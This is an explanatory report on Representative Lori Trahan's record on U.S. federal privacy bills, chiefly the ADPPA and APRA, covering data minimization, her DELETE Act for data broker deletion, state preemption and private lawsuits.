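# Lori Trahan's positions on federal privacy law, the ADPPA and the APRA

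## What were the ADPPA and the APRA, and what did Trahan do on each?

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 were bills in the U.S. Congress. Either would have been the country's first comprehensive privacy law, covering personal data across most of the economy instead of leaving it to separate laws for health, finance or children. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved the ADPPA, but the full House never voted on it. The APRA passed a subcommittee but did not advance further.

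Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has represented the third district of Massachusetts since 2019 and sat on the committee while it worked on both bills. Much of her legislative work concerns technology companies. *Push for Independent Research in Tech Accountability Legislation* (Perrino, 2024) says one of her earlier bills, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, had "a comprehensive scheme to enable independent research" on online platforms. Most of her work on the APRA also concerned outside researchers. She did not lead either privacy bill, but contributed to them through amendments, requests to the drafters and remarks in committee.

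### Why there was no federal law

Congress has passed privacy laws one sector at a time. *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, lists them. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act covers health care providers and insurers. Other statutes cover student records, genetic data, banks and credit bureaus, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services for children aged 12 and under.

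Most other businesses answer only to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, under its general power against unfair or deceptive practices. The committee considered that power too narrow. The FTC must prove either that people suffered a substantial injury that they could not avoid and that no benefit outweighs, or that a company broke its own promises about data. No federal law requires these companies to make such promises. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC could not use section 13(b) of its founding statute to recover money for consumers.

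Companies therefore usually operate under notice and consent, which lets them use data largely as they like once they have disclosed the use and the person has agreed. Both bills were based instead on data minimization, a rule that companies may collect and use only the personal data they need for a permitted purpose, such as providing what the customer asked for.

By 2022 California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had their own privacy laws, which differed in scope and enforcement. The committee quoted an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that a separate law in every state could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years.

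That raised the question of preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. Floor preemption overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. Ceiling preemption overrides the more protective ones too. Companies that operate nationally mostly wanted a ceiling so that they would have one set of rules. California's officials and its members of Congress wanted a floor because they had a strong state law to defend.

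Congress was also divided over a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies for breaking the law. Business groups feared that firms would face many weak claims and settle them because settling costs less than a trial. Supporters did not want enforcement to depend on one agency's budget and priorities. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, said in 2022 that preemption had "long been a key sticking point", and in 2024 he named preemption and private lawsuits as two of the most hotly debated issues in privacy legislation. A bill that satisfied one side on either issue tended to lose the other side's support, so any workable bill had to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on the other.

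### The ADPPA in 2022

The ADPPA was such a trade, combining preemption of many state laws with a limited and delayed right to sue. It began as a draft of 2 June 2022, which Hunton's *House Subcommittee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022) reports was called "Three Corners". Three of the four leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees supported the draft: Pallone, then the House committee's chairman; Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, its senior Republican; and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Senate committee's senior Republican. The fourth, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, did not.

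Besides data minimization, the draft had rules for data brokers, which it called "third-party collecting entities". These are companies that sell or share data on people with whom they have no direct dealings. The draft also placed extra duties on "large data holders", which the committee-approved version defined as companies with annual revenue of at least $250 million that handled the data of more than five million people or devices and the sensitive data of more than 200,000. Those duties included algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company documents the harm its automated system may cause and the steps taken to reduce it.

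Pallone, Rodgers, Jan Schakowsky of Illinois and Gus Bilirakis of Florida introduced the bill on 21 June as H.R. 8152. Two days later the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce held a markup, a session where members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it. The subcommittee adopted Pallone's substitute text and advanced the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how any member voted.

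When the full committee met on 20 July, Pallone offered another substitute. According to Byte Back (2022), a privacy law blog, the new text would let people sue two years after the law took effect, instead of four, and would exempt small businesses from those suits. It would also give California's privacy agency explicit power to enforce the federal law in California, and add race, religion, union membership and browsing history across websites to the definition of sensitive data.

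Members then offered amendments to the substitute, and six passed by voice vote. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet* (2022) lists Trahan as the sponsor of one, amendment 1b (file name H8152_FC_AMDT_02), but does not describe its content.

Press accounts do not show which amendment was Trahan's, because they describe amendments without naming the members who proposed them. *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee* (Hendrix, 2022) mentions one that exempted the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and another that clarified how independent researchers could obtain and handle data. *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes others on data sharing for health research, security rules and firms with fewer than 15 employees. Trahan's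 other bills make the researcher amendment the natural guess, but five other members also won amendments by voice vote that day, and what amendment 1b changed is unconfirmed.

The committee approved the amended bill by 53 votes to 2. According to Hendrix, the only members against were Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, both California Democrats, so Trahan did not oppose it. The action sheet lists only totals, so it does not confirm that she was among the 53, but her Twitter post the same day leaves little doubt that she supported the bill. "Big news!" she wrote. "This legislation will limit the amount of data companies can collect". She also said it would protect children online and let people opt out of "surveillance-based advertising". The post does not mention preemption, private lawsuits or algorithms, and no fuller statement by her from that day has come to light.

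IAPP noted that no comprehensive privacy bill had previously become eligible for a vote in either full chamber. The ADPPA got no further, and the resistance came largely from Trahan's own party, which then held majorities in both the House and the Senate. Californians on the committee objected that their state would lose its power to go beyond federal law, and the committee had just rejected an Eshoo amendment to preserve that power. Doris Matsui of California voted to advance the bill only "for more discussion because we aren't there yet", and other members also warned that they might vote against it on the floor. The day before the committee vote, ten state attorneys general had written to congressional leaders to ask for a federal law that set minimum protections and let states go further.

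Cantwell, whose support Byte Back called crucial in the Senate, had been unwilling to support the bill. House leaders therefore faced a fight with the California delegation over a bill with no clear path through the Senate. Time was also short, with the August recess nine days away and midterm elections in November. The committee filed its formal report on 30 December 2022, four days before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed.

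### The APRA in 2024

Republicans took control of the House in 2023, and Rodgers became the committee's chair. On 7 April 2024, she and Cantwell released the American Privacy Rights Act as a joint discussion draft, a text circulated before a bill is formally introduced. Cantwell had opposed the ADPPA. Pallone, the ADPPA's chief sponsor, was openly displeased with parts of the new draft at a hearing on 17 April. IAPP's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee* described his reaction as surprising, given his earlier partnership with Rodgers.

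The agenda for that hearing included two of Trahan's bills, the DELETE Act on data brokers and the TLDR Act on terms of service (Benton Institute, *Legislative Solutions To Protect Kids Online And Ensure Americans’ Data Privacy Rights*, 2024). There, she pressed for stronger provisions on data brokers (Route Fifty, *National DELETE Act included in privacy discussions*, 2024).

Trahan also wanted changes to the draft's treatment of research. The ADPPA permitted the use of personal data for public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest, so a company could have shared such data with a university study. The April draft of the APRA was much tighter. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, set out the problems in a letter of 20 May to Rodgers and Cantwell. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other universities also signed it. Under the draft, researchers would have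 to work with de-identified data, stripped of anything that could link it to a person. The signatories argued that this would make studies harder to check or repeat and could erase small or vulnerable groups from the results. The research exception also seemed to them to cover only data already collected for another purpose under the act, although academics usually have no other purpose. They asked Rodgers and Cantwell to restore the ADPPA's wording.

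A revised draft appeared on 22 May, the day before the subcommittee's markup. It treated public interest research as a separate activity that required express consent for sensitive data, according to the Center for American Progress' *CAP Authors Letter Addressing Public Interest Research* (2024). It also gave people a central way to ask data brokers to delete their data.

At the markup on 23 May, Trahan said she was "glad to see the changes I suggested" in the new text, and named both. Her share of the credit is difficult to judge, because the think tank's coalition had also asked for the research change, and Perrino thought the letter campaign appeared to have persuaded lawmakers. Her colleague Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, worried that an exemption limited to public and peer-reviewed work would hamper research on drugs and treatments.

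Trahan submitted two letters for the record that day, and the House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce's *Documents for the record* (2024) reproduces both in full. One was the letter of 20 May, and the drafters had by then largely met its main request. The other, dated 17 May, came from groups including the American Psychological Association, the Anti-Defamation League and Issue One, and it went well beyond the APRA. The groups wanted large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, publish assessments of the risks to minors and to privacy, submit to annual independent audits, and keep public libraries of the advertisements they carry. They also wanted legal protection for researchers who follow privacy and security safeguards. Submitting a letter does not commit a member to every request in it, but this last request matched one of Trahan's own proposals.

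Trahan had filed an amendment to the APRA to give researchers a safe harbor from legal liability when they collect public information from online platforms on "matters of public concern". Its wording was nearly identical to a provision in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that had stalled in the Senate. Subcommittee members deferred all of the day's amendments to the full committee, so hers got no vote. They then advanced the draft unanimously.

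At the same session, it took up the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a separate bill on the design of social media for minors. Trahan complained that the Senate had replaced KOSA's original program to give researchers access to data with "a limited series of studies". Pallone wanted to delete the studies. Trahan agreed that the section needed work, but asked her colleagues to restore the original program.

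The full committee never considered her APRA amendment. On 20 June its leaders released a third draft without the earlier provisions on civil rights and algorithms, and on 25 June members formally introduced the APRA as H.R. 8818. The committee was due to mark up the bill on 27 June but cancelled the markup that day with little notice, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024). Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024), a law firm's account, attributes the cancellation to strong Republican opposition to the private right of action. House Republican leaders had already been withholding support in May because they objected to private lawsuits and considered the preemption too weak. No known statement by Trahan addresses the third draft or the cancellation.

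### The last attempt, September 2024

The APRA came before the committee once more on 18 September 2024, at a markup of children's bills. Pallone offered a modified version to replace the whole of H.R. 7890, a bill to update COPPA. According to the transcript in Miller (2024), *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance*, Pallone said his text was nearly identical to the June version, except that it had no private right of action and did not expressly preempt state law. He had cut these two most contested subjects in the hope of "sparking renewed bipartisan conversation", and he withdrew the amendment as soon as he had explained it. Rodgers thanked him and said the fight would continue. Trahan did not speak on the amendment.

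She did speak for a narrower Pallone amendment that would have barred data brokers from collecting, using or transferring the personal information of children and teens. Congress had passed a law earlier that year to stop brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Trahan pointed out that the amendment used that law's definition of a data broker. She argued that a narrower definition would let brokers that could not send Americans' data to foreign adversaries still sell children's data "to everyone else". Pallone withdrew this amendment too, at Rodgers's request.

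Trahan also proposed her safe harbor again, this time as an amendment to KOSA that covered journalists as well as researchers. She said companies block access through their terms of service and "wield legal threats like a cudgel". She withdrew the amendment after Bilirakis, KOSA's sponsor, promised to work on the idea with her.

The APRA expired with that Congress on 3 January 2025. In May, Trahan told a hearing on AI regulation that Republican leaders had "killed comprehensive privacy legislation to minimize data collection and ensure proper use" (Trahan, 2025, *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan*). She was referring to the committee's years under Republican control, and her remark fairly describes the cancelled markup. But the ADPPA, which she had celebrated in 2022, had stalled under Democratic majorities.

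## How much personal data does Trahan think companies should be allowed to keep?

Trahan supports limits on how much data companies collect, but she has not set out a detailed rule of her own. She praised the ADPPA in 2022 for limiting collection, and in 2025 she blamed Republican leaders for killing a law that would do the same. She is not known to have discussed the wording of the data minimization rule in either the ADPPA or the APRA, or to have said which uses of data it should allow. Her own bills address narrower problems, such as how hard it is to get off data brokers' lists and how long terms of service are.

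### The ADPPA's rule

Section 101 of the ADPPA, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported it in December 2022, sets out the general test. A company may collect, process or transfer personal data only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the person has requested, or to pursue a purpose that the bill lists. The test covers any information that a company could reasonably link to a person or device, including an IP address or an advertising identifier, but not employee data, publicly available information or de-identified data.

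The list has 17 purposes. Most are routine ways of serving customers or protecting the business, such as billing, shipping, checking a user's identity, honoring a warranty, stopping fraud and obeying the law. The list also includes public interest research and preventing death or serious injury. A company could also repair or improve its product, or advertise, using data it had already lawfully collected. The bill left it to the FTC to explain what counts as necessary and proportionate, taking into account the company's size, the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected.

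Consent is not on the list, so a company could not get data it does not need by adding a line to its privacy policy and asking the user to accept, as it can under notice and consent.

Section 102 has a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes health and financial details, private messages, fingerprints, religion, data on children under 17 and location data accurate to within 1,850 feet. A company could collect or process such data only where "strictly necessary" for the requested service or for a shorter list of purposes that leaves out advertising. It would generally need the person's express consent to pass the data to another company, with exceptions for cases such as legal obligations and imminent injury. It would have to ask for that consent in a standalone request, and refusing could take no more steps than accepting.

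The sensitive category also includes a record of someone's activity across websites. Together, these clauses appear to prohibit advertising based on that record, even for people who never opted out. That is stronger than the right to opt out of "surveillance-based advertising" that Trahan praised in 2022.

Section 208 of the ADPPA required companies to delete data once they no longer needed it for the purpose for which they had collected or used it, unless the person expressly agreed to let them keep it. The bill set no general time limit on keeping data.

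### What the APRA changed

The revised APRA draft of May 2024, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), followed the same plan with different wording. A company's use of data had to be "necessary, proportionate, and limited", without the word "reasonably", and a company relying on a listed purpose had to be able to show that it met this standard. The draft also applied the test directly to keeping data, which section 101 of the ADPPA did not mention.

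Some of the APRA's changes were stricter. A company would have to de-identify customers' data before reusing it to improve its product, while the ADPPA let the company use the data as it was. Companies would generally need express consent to collect biometric or genetic data. They would have to delete it once they had fulfilled the purpose or three years after the person last dealt with them, whichever came first, with exceptions for purposes such as security and legal claims.

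Other changes loosened the rules. The draft dropped the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data and let companies use browsing history from across the web for targeted advertising unless the person opted out. It also exempted small businesses from the privacy rules. Trahan has made no known statement comparing the two versions.

### A flashlight app under each rule

Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, explained minimization to a House subcommittee in June 2026 by saying that she expects a weather app to collect her location but does not expect a flashlight app to do so (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing on SECURE Data*). Suppose a flashlight app does collect it and sells the records to a data broker.

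Under notice and consent, the developer writes in its privacy policy that it collects location data for marketing and shares it with partners. The user taps "accept", usually without reading the policy, and the app starts collecting. If the policy is accurate, the FTC can stop the sale only by proving that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury.

The ADPPA would bar the flashlight app from collecting a user's location. A phone's light works without location data, so the data is not necessary for the service, let alone strictly necessary. The advertising purposes would not permit the collection, because they cover only data that a company has already collected lawfully. The user's consent would not permit it either, so the developer would have no lawful location data to sell. The weather app could collect location data because it needs the data for a local forecast, but it would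 have to get at least a separate, express consent before selling it.

The result is the same under the May 2024 APRA draft, unless the small-business exemption covers the developer. A flashlight app does not need to collect or sell the user's location. The user's consent would not make the sale legal, because the sale must pass the general test as well as meet the draft's consent rule for sensitive data.

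The lists of permitted purposes are a weaker part of both bills. At the April 2024 hearing on the APRA, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that data brokers could interpret the fraud-prevention purpose broadly, according to the Tiber Creek Group's summary of the hearing. For example, the flashlight developer might claim that the company buying its location data uses it to detect stolen credit cards. Whether the sale was legal would then depend on how strictly the FTC and the courts read the word "necessary".

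### One deletion request for every data broker

Trahan's DELETE Act deals with the buyer in this example. When she introduced it, she said that once a broker has someone's phone number or web history, "it becomes nearly impossible to get it removed", according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers introduce DELETE Act to protect data privacy*. People in states without a deletion system must ask each broker separately. According to a coalition letter supporting the bill, published by the National Consumer Law Center, there are more than 500 broker websites, and brokers repost people's information when they find it again elsewhere.

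The stated purpose of H.R. 4311, in the text of U.S. Congress' *DELETE Act*, is the "simultaneous deletion" of a person's information across all data brokers. Several versions of the proposal show how the system would work:

1. A person fills in a form on an FTC website, free of charge, with identifiers such as a home address. The free website appears in a draft of February 2022 from the U.S. House of Representatives (2022).
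2. The system hashes each identifier, which means converting it into a scrambled string that is hard to turn back into the original. It first adds random characters, called a salt, to make the string harder to guess. An amendment that Trahan drafted in February 2024, from the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), requires both steps.
3. The FTC keeps a separate registry of hashes for each type of identifier. Only brokers registered with the FTC may check their own records against these registries, and they pay an annual fee for access.
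4. When a record matches, the broker deletes the person's data and may not collect more without consent. PolicySoup's *DELETE Act* (2025), a bill tracker's summary of the latest version, gives brokers 31 days.

The hashing is useful because a plain list of everyone who had asked for privacy, with their addresses and phone numbers, would be valuable to a broker or a thief.

Trahan introduced the DELETE Act as H.R. 4311 on 22 June 2023, and it went to a subcommittee the next day, according to ProPublica's *DELETE Act* (2023). She reintroduced it as H.R. 2612 on 2 April 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *DELETE Act*, 2025). It was still in committee in June 2026.

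Section 206 of the ADPPA had much the same aim. Brokers with data on more than 5,000 people or devices would have to register with the FTC each year and pay $100, and the FTC would publish a searchable list of them. One "Do Not Collect" request would reach every registered broker except credit bureaus. Each broker would have 30 days to delete the person's data and could not collect more without express consent. Unlike Trahan's bill, the section did not prescribe a way to match requests with records. A broker that failed to register would face a fine of $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year. A large broker could easily afford that, although the bill's other penalties would still apply.

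The APRA's first draft, in April 2024, did not let people use a single request to delete their data from all brokers. The Record's *Data broker provisions in draft privacy legislation too weak, lawmakers say* quoted a critic who said that a person would have to visit 871 brokers' websites. At the hearing on 17 April, Trahan asked how the draft's broker provisions differed from her DELETE Act. Jain replied that adding her bill's central deletion system would strengthen the APRA, and he gave Pallone a similar answer.

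The May draft added the system, which had two separate requests, "Do Not Collect" and "Delete My Data", each with a 30-day deadline. Brokers would have to honor only requests that people made themselves, so a privacy service could not use the system on a customer's behalf.

Trahan said at the May markup that she had suggested this change, but the wording may not have come from her bill, since the ADPPA had contained a version of it two years earlier. Her February 2022 draft is four months older than the first draft of the ADPPA, but no known source connects her proposal with section 206 of the ADPPA.

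California has already put the idea into practice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's Delete Act in October 2023, and its deletion system opened to residents in January 2026. Both the California system and Trahan's depend on brokers registering, with the FTC in Trahan's case, so they differ less than Route Fifty suggested. Route Fifty described the state law as broader because it makes brokers register and disclose the types of information they collect.

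### Shorter terms of service

At the April 2024 hearing, Trahan also asked about her Terms-of-service Labeling, Design and Readability (TLDR) Act (H.R. 4568). It would require companies to write standardized summaries of their terms of service that children and parents can understand. Ava Smithing of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, answered that existing policies are so long and complicated that they discourage users from reading them.

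The ADPPA and the APRA had a requirement similar to the terms-of-service summaries in Trahan's bill, but for data practices. Large data holders would have to publish a notice of no more than 500 words, or 550 for versions of the APRA notice in languages other than English, explaining people's rights and pointing out any practice that involved sensitive data or might surprise them. The FTC would provide templates. Trahan's summaries would cover more than personal data, because terms of service also deal with matters such as account rules and legal disputes. No known source traces the notices to her bill.

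Summaries and short notices improve the notice-and-consent system but don't replace it. If the flashlight app's developer had to state plainly that it sells users' location, some users would delete the app, but the developer could keep selling the location of the rest.

### The SECURE Data Act

In 2026 Republicans proposed a comprehensive privacy law with a much looser limit on data. A working group of committee Republicans spent 15 months developing the bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), which John Joyce of Pennsylvania sponsored. Joyce said it built on the laws of more than 20 states. Fitzgerald traced most of those laws to a draft that technology companies had written in Washington State. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's chairman, replied that the working group had consulted hundreds of people and groups and had not written its bill that way. The Subcommittee on Commerce,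 Manufacturing, and Trade held a hearing on the bill on 3 June 2026.

The bill has a section on data minimization, but Pallone and Fitzgerald said it lets companies use data for any purpose they disclose. Sensitive data, including precise location, also requires consent. If Pallone and Fitzgerald are right, the flashlight app could keep selling the location of users who agreed.

Trahan thanked Joyce for his work but said that the bill "fails to meet the moment". She used her five minutes to question Fitzgerald about data brokers, beginning with AI. She said anyone with access to an AI model can buy a person's data from a broker and combine it with other data to paint "a very intimate picture of your life". The results could include the person's sexual orientation, income and place of worship. Fitzgerald agreed that AI was making such inferences easier and said companies were using them to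 set individual prices. The ADPPA had partly dealt with the problem, because its definition of personal data included inferences about a person as well as the facts behind them.

Trahan then turned to opting out. The SECURE Data Act would make brokers honor opt-out requests, but people would have to contact each broker, perhaps "hundreds, if not thousands of times". She offered the DELETE Act as the alternative. Fitzgerald said that about 300,000 Californians had used their state's system in its first five months, which she took as a sign of strong demand. That is less than one percent of California's population, so even a simple system may leave most people's data with brokers unless they hear about it and use it.

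Her last subject was de-identified data. The bill would not let people demand that companies delete this data, and brokers could keep selling it if buyers promised not to re-identify anyone. Fitzgerald said that companies had linked such data back to individuals many times, but she was more concerned about a related exemption for pseudonymous data, which replaces a name with a label such as an advertising identifier. Companies track people by these labels, so she thought the exemption made the right to opt out almost meaningless.

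Trahan's objection applies in part to the earlier bills. The ADPPA, which she supported, and the May 2024 APRA draft also exempted de-identified data, but required companies to guard against re-identification, promise publicly not to attempt it and bind buyers by contract to do the same. Neither bill had a general exemption for pseudonymous data, and the ADPPA expressly counted advertising identifiers as personal data.

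Supporters of the SECURE Data Act argued that a stricter rule would hurt the economy. Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, compared the minimization standards in the previous Congress's bill to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. He said European-style standards could cost the United States up to $123 billion and 340,000 jobs, but did not name the analysis behind these figures. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small firms already struggling with costs could not risk such rules. Trahan did not respond to these points in her questions.

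The small-business argument is weaker against the APRA, which exempted small businesses, than against the ADPPA, which mostly gave them lighter duties. The comparison with Europe is less clear than Balderson suggested. Tyler Bridegan, who used to lead privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general and spoke in favor of a federal law, called the SECURE Data Act "conceptually similar" to the GDPR because both require consent for sensitive data.

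Fitzgerald responded to the bill's supporters that disclosure alone does not limit companies. If a company breaks the rule only when it fails to disclose a purpose, it has an incentive to list as many purposes as it can, a result she called "data maximization". She added that people often cannot realistically refuse a company's terms. Each soccer team her son joins requires a new app, and she must accept its terms or keep him off the team. Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, shared some of this doubt and asked how companies could obtain informed consent from millions of people who click through long documents.

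Bridegan had more confidence in consent and considered minimization vaguer and harder to enforce. He said Texas had more than once recovered over $1 billion under laws that depend on consent, because the company must prove that each person's agreement was specific and informed. But he noted that California had relied on its minimization rule in a settlement with a carmaker weeks earlier.

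## Does Trahan think federal law should override state privacy laws and let people sue?

Trahan has made no known statement on whether the ADPPA or the APRA should have overridden state laws or let people sue. The best evidence is her vote for the ADPPA, a bill that would have done both within limits. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022) lists her among the members who voted to send it to the full House. But members often accept clauses they dislike to get a bill through, so her vote shows only that she was willing to accept these two provisions. In November 2026 she called for floor preemption, but that was in a proposal on AI.

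### The trade in the ADPPA

Earlier bills tended to give one side what it wanted on both state preemption and private lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) compares several of them. Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act let people sue and overrode state laws only if they were less protective. The Control Our Data Act, a draft that the House committee's Republicans released in November 2021, overrode state laws and did not let people sue. The ADPPA combined the Republicans' preemption with Cantwell's private lawsuits but limited both.

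Section 404 of the ADPPA barred states from adopting or keeping any law "covered by the provisions of this Act". This was ceiling preemption, meaning the Act would override state laws on the same subject even if they protected people better. The version the committee approved listed 19 exceptions. Most preserved state law on a whole subject, such as civil rights, crimes, contracts, health information, facial recognition, the privacy of employees and students, or notice of data breaches. A few preserved particular statutes, such as Illinois's laws on biometric and genetic information and the section of California's civil code that lets victims of data breaches sue.

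States could also keep their general consumer protection laws, but nobody could use a violation of the ADPPA as an element of a claim under those laws. Otherwise, plaintiffs could have avoided the bill's limits on private suits by bringing the same complaint under state law.

Section 404(c) also made it less clear which state laws the bill would preempt. It preserved "any statute creating a remedy for civil relief". Read literally, that could save a state privacy law just because it lets people sue, which would undo much of the preemption. A court would probably have looked for a narrower reading, since Congress would be unlikely to preempt state privacy laws in one clause and preserve them in another. The Congressional Research Service noted that members had already asked in June 2022 whether the preemption provision was clear enough.

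### Who could sue, and for what

Section 403 let a person or a group of people sue a company in federal court, but only for breaking certain parts of the law. These included the rules on sensitive data, privacy policies, access and deletion, opting out, children's data, discrimination and security. They did not include the general data minimization test in section 101, so only the FTC or a state could take a shoe store to court for collecting customers' birthdays for no good reason. A user of the flashlight app could sue over the sale of location data, because section 102 covers precise location as sensitive data.

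That user would have had to wait to sue, because the law would have taken effect 180 days after enactment and private suits could have begun only two years after that. If the president had signed it on 1 January 2023, people could have filed the first suits at the end of June 2025.

Before suing, the user would have to notify the FTC and the state's attorney general in writing, and those offices would have 60 days to say whether they would join the case. The section does not explicitly require the user to wait for their answer. But if the user's lawyer sent the developer a letter demanding money before the 60 days were up, the letter would count as sent in bad faith and would be unlawful. Any such letter would also have to include a set sentence directing the developer to the FTC's description of people's rights under the law. If the sentence was missing, the court could dismiss the case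 until the lawyer added it.

A user who wanted a court order to stop the sales would also have to give the developer 45 days' notice. If the developer fixed the problem in that time and promised in writing not to repeat it, the court could dismiss the request. A developer could get a dismissal this way only once for the same underlying violation. The notice requirement also applied to any suit against a business that qualified for the bill's small-business protections.

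A user who won could get compensation for actual losses, a court order, a declaration that the company had broken the law, and reasonable legal fees. The section set no fixed sum per violation, which matters because it is hard to put a dollar figure on the harm when an app sells a record of someone's movements.

A company was exempt from private suits if it had annual revenue under $25 million, had data on fewer than 50,000 people, and earned less than half its revenue from transferring personal data. A flashlight app developer with 40,000 users would be exempt if it earned most of its money from subscriptions, but not if it earned most of it by selling users' locations.

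Arbitration clauses might have blocked more suits than any of these rules. Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The ADPPA would have voided such clauses for people under 18 and for claims about physical harm or gender-based or partner violence. It would have voided agreements not to join a group lawsuit only for people under 18. An adult who accepted the flashlight app's terms could therefore have lost the chance to go to court.

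Cantwell said the bill had "major enforcement holes". Her committee's staff wrote in a memo that it would make women "jump through arbitrary, drawn-out hoops" to sue over misuse of their health data, according to *ADPPA Advances. But what about the elephant?* in the newsletter The Nexus of Privacy. The newsletter thought the July version, which shortened the wait but kept the notices, had not met the staff's concerns. EPIC was more satisfied and had urged committee members to support the amended bill. Its *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Advances in Congress* (2022) listed enforcement by individuals among the bill's provisions.

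### What the APRA changed

The APRA kept the ADPPA's approach to preemption. The bill would have overridden state laws "covered by the provisions" of the act, with a long list of exceptions, including general consumer protection laws and laws on employee privacy and health information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). In some cases, it would have given people who sued under the federal law the remedies that Illinois or California law already provided.

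The bigger changes were to private lawsuits. People could sue as soon as the law took effect, without the ADPPA's two-year wait. They could sue over the use or disclosure of sensitive data without consent, over a refusal to honor rights such as access and deletion, and over security failures that led to a breach. As in the ADPPA, a winner could get actual damages, legal fees and a court order.

The draft still required notice before a suit and still let a company avoid a court order by fixing the problem. But neither rule applied if the person claimed a "substantial privacy harm". A person with such a claim, or one involving a minor, could also go to federal court despite an arbitration clause. This was a significant gain for adults, who could avoid arbitration under the ADPPA only in cases of physical harm or certain kinds of violence.

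The May 2024 draft of the APRA let "persons" sue instead of "individuals". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that courts often read "persons" to include businesses, so companies might have been able to sue one another. But the bill exempted small businesses from its privacy rules, so people could not have sued them under those rules.

Trahan suggested changes to this draft's provisions on research and data brokers. She is not known to have asked for changes to its preemption of state laws or to its private right of action, which drew Republican objections that helped stop the bill a month later.

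### The Eshoo amendment

The committee voted directly on floor preemption once, on 20 July 2022. According to Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*, Eshoo proposed replacing the ADPPA's preemption language with a clause saying that state laws offering greater protection would not conflict with the federal law. The rest of the bill would have stayed the same.

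Eshoo argued that the amendment would help every state, not only California. She said states needed room to respond to new technology, and Congress had not shown that it could respond in time. She answered the objection that businesses would face a patchwork of rules by saying that Congress had historically let states go further where feasible. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Congresswoman Says No to ADPPA Citing Preemption of California Law* (2022) adds that she was worried about reproductive health data after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion that June.

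Opponents from both parties thought the amendment would destroy the deal. Billy Long, a Missouri Republican, asked what the point of the bill was if California kept its own law. Pallone said that "no state has a law as strong" as the ADPPA and that the bill already made exceptions where California's law was stronger. He also feared losing the support of Republicans, who wanted preemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022).

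The amendment failed 8 to 48. Eshoo told the newspaper she had her head handed to her "on a platter" but did not regret proposing it.

How Trahan voted is unconfirmed. The committee's action sheet gives only the totals, and no known account of the session says which side she took. IAPP reported that the committee's Californians supported Eshoo. According to the Los Angeles Times, there were seven of them, so at least one of Eshoo's eight votes came from a member from another state.

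Trahan's state had less to lose from a federal ceiling on state privacy laws than Eshoo's did. California had a comprehensive privacy law and an agency to enforce it, while Massachusetts had no such law. For most people in Trahan's district, the ADPPA would have added protections without taking away an equivalent state law. It would also have limited what Massachusetts could do later, the concern Eshoo raised about new technology.

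### The business case, and the replies

The main business argument for overriding state privacy laws is cost. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated that 50 state laws could cost $1 trillion, with at least $200 billion of that falling on small businesses, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee quoted the estimate. A large company can hire lawyers to track every state's rules, but a small online shop may have customers in 30 states and no lawyer. The R Street Institute, a think tank whose own research has called for a uniform federal law, wrote in *Marking Up Momentum* that replacing the patchwork of state laws was clearly one of the ADPPA's goals.

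Supporters also say a single standard is fairer to the public. At the June 2026 hearing on the SECURE Data Act, one supporter complained that whether the law protects Americans' data "depends entirely on which state they're in", according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade Hosts Hearing*. This is a good argument for a federal law, but it does not require stopping states from setting stronger protections, because a federal minimum would also cover people in states with no privacy law.

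The cost argument is harder for supporters of a floor to answer, because companies would still have to follow every state law that went further. They could apply the strictest state's rules to everyone, but then one state would in effect set national policy. Still, the savings from a ceiling are uncertain, because the $1 trillion figure assumes that every state passes its own law, and the ADPPA's exceptions would have left companies with different state rules on subjects such as health data and facial recognition.

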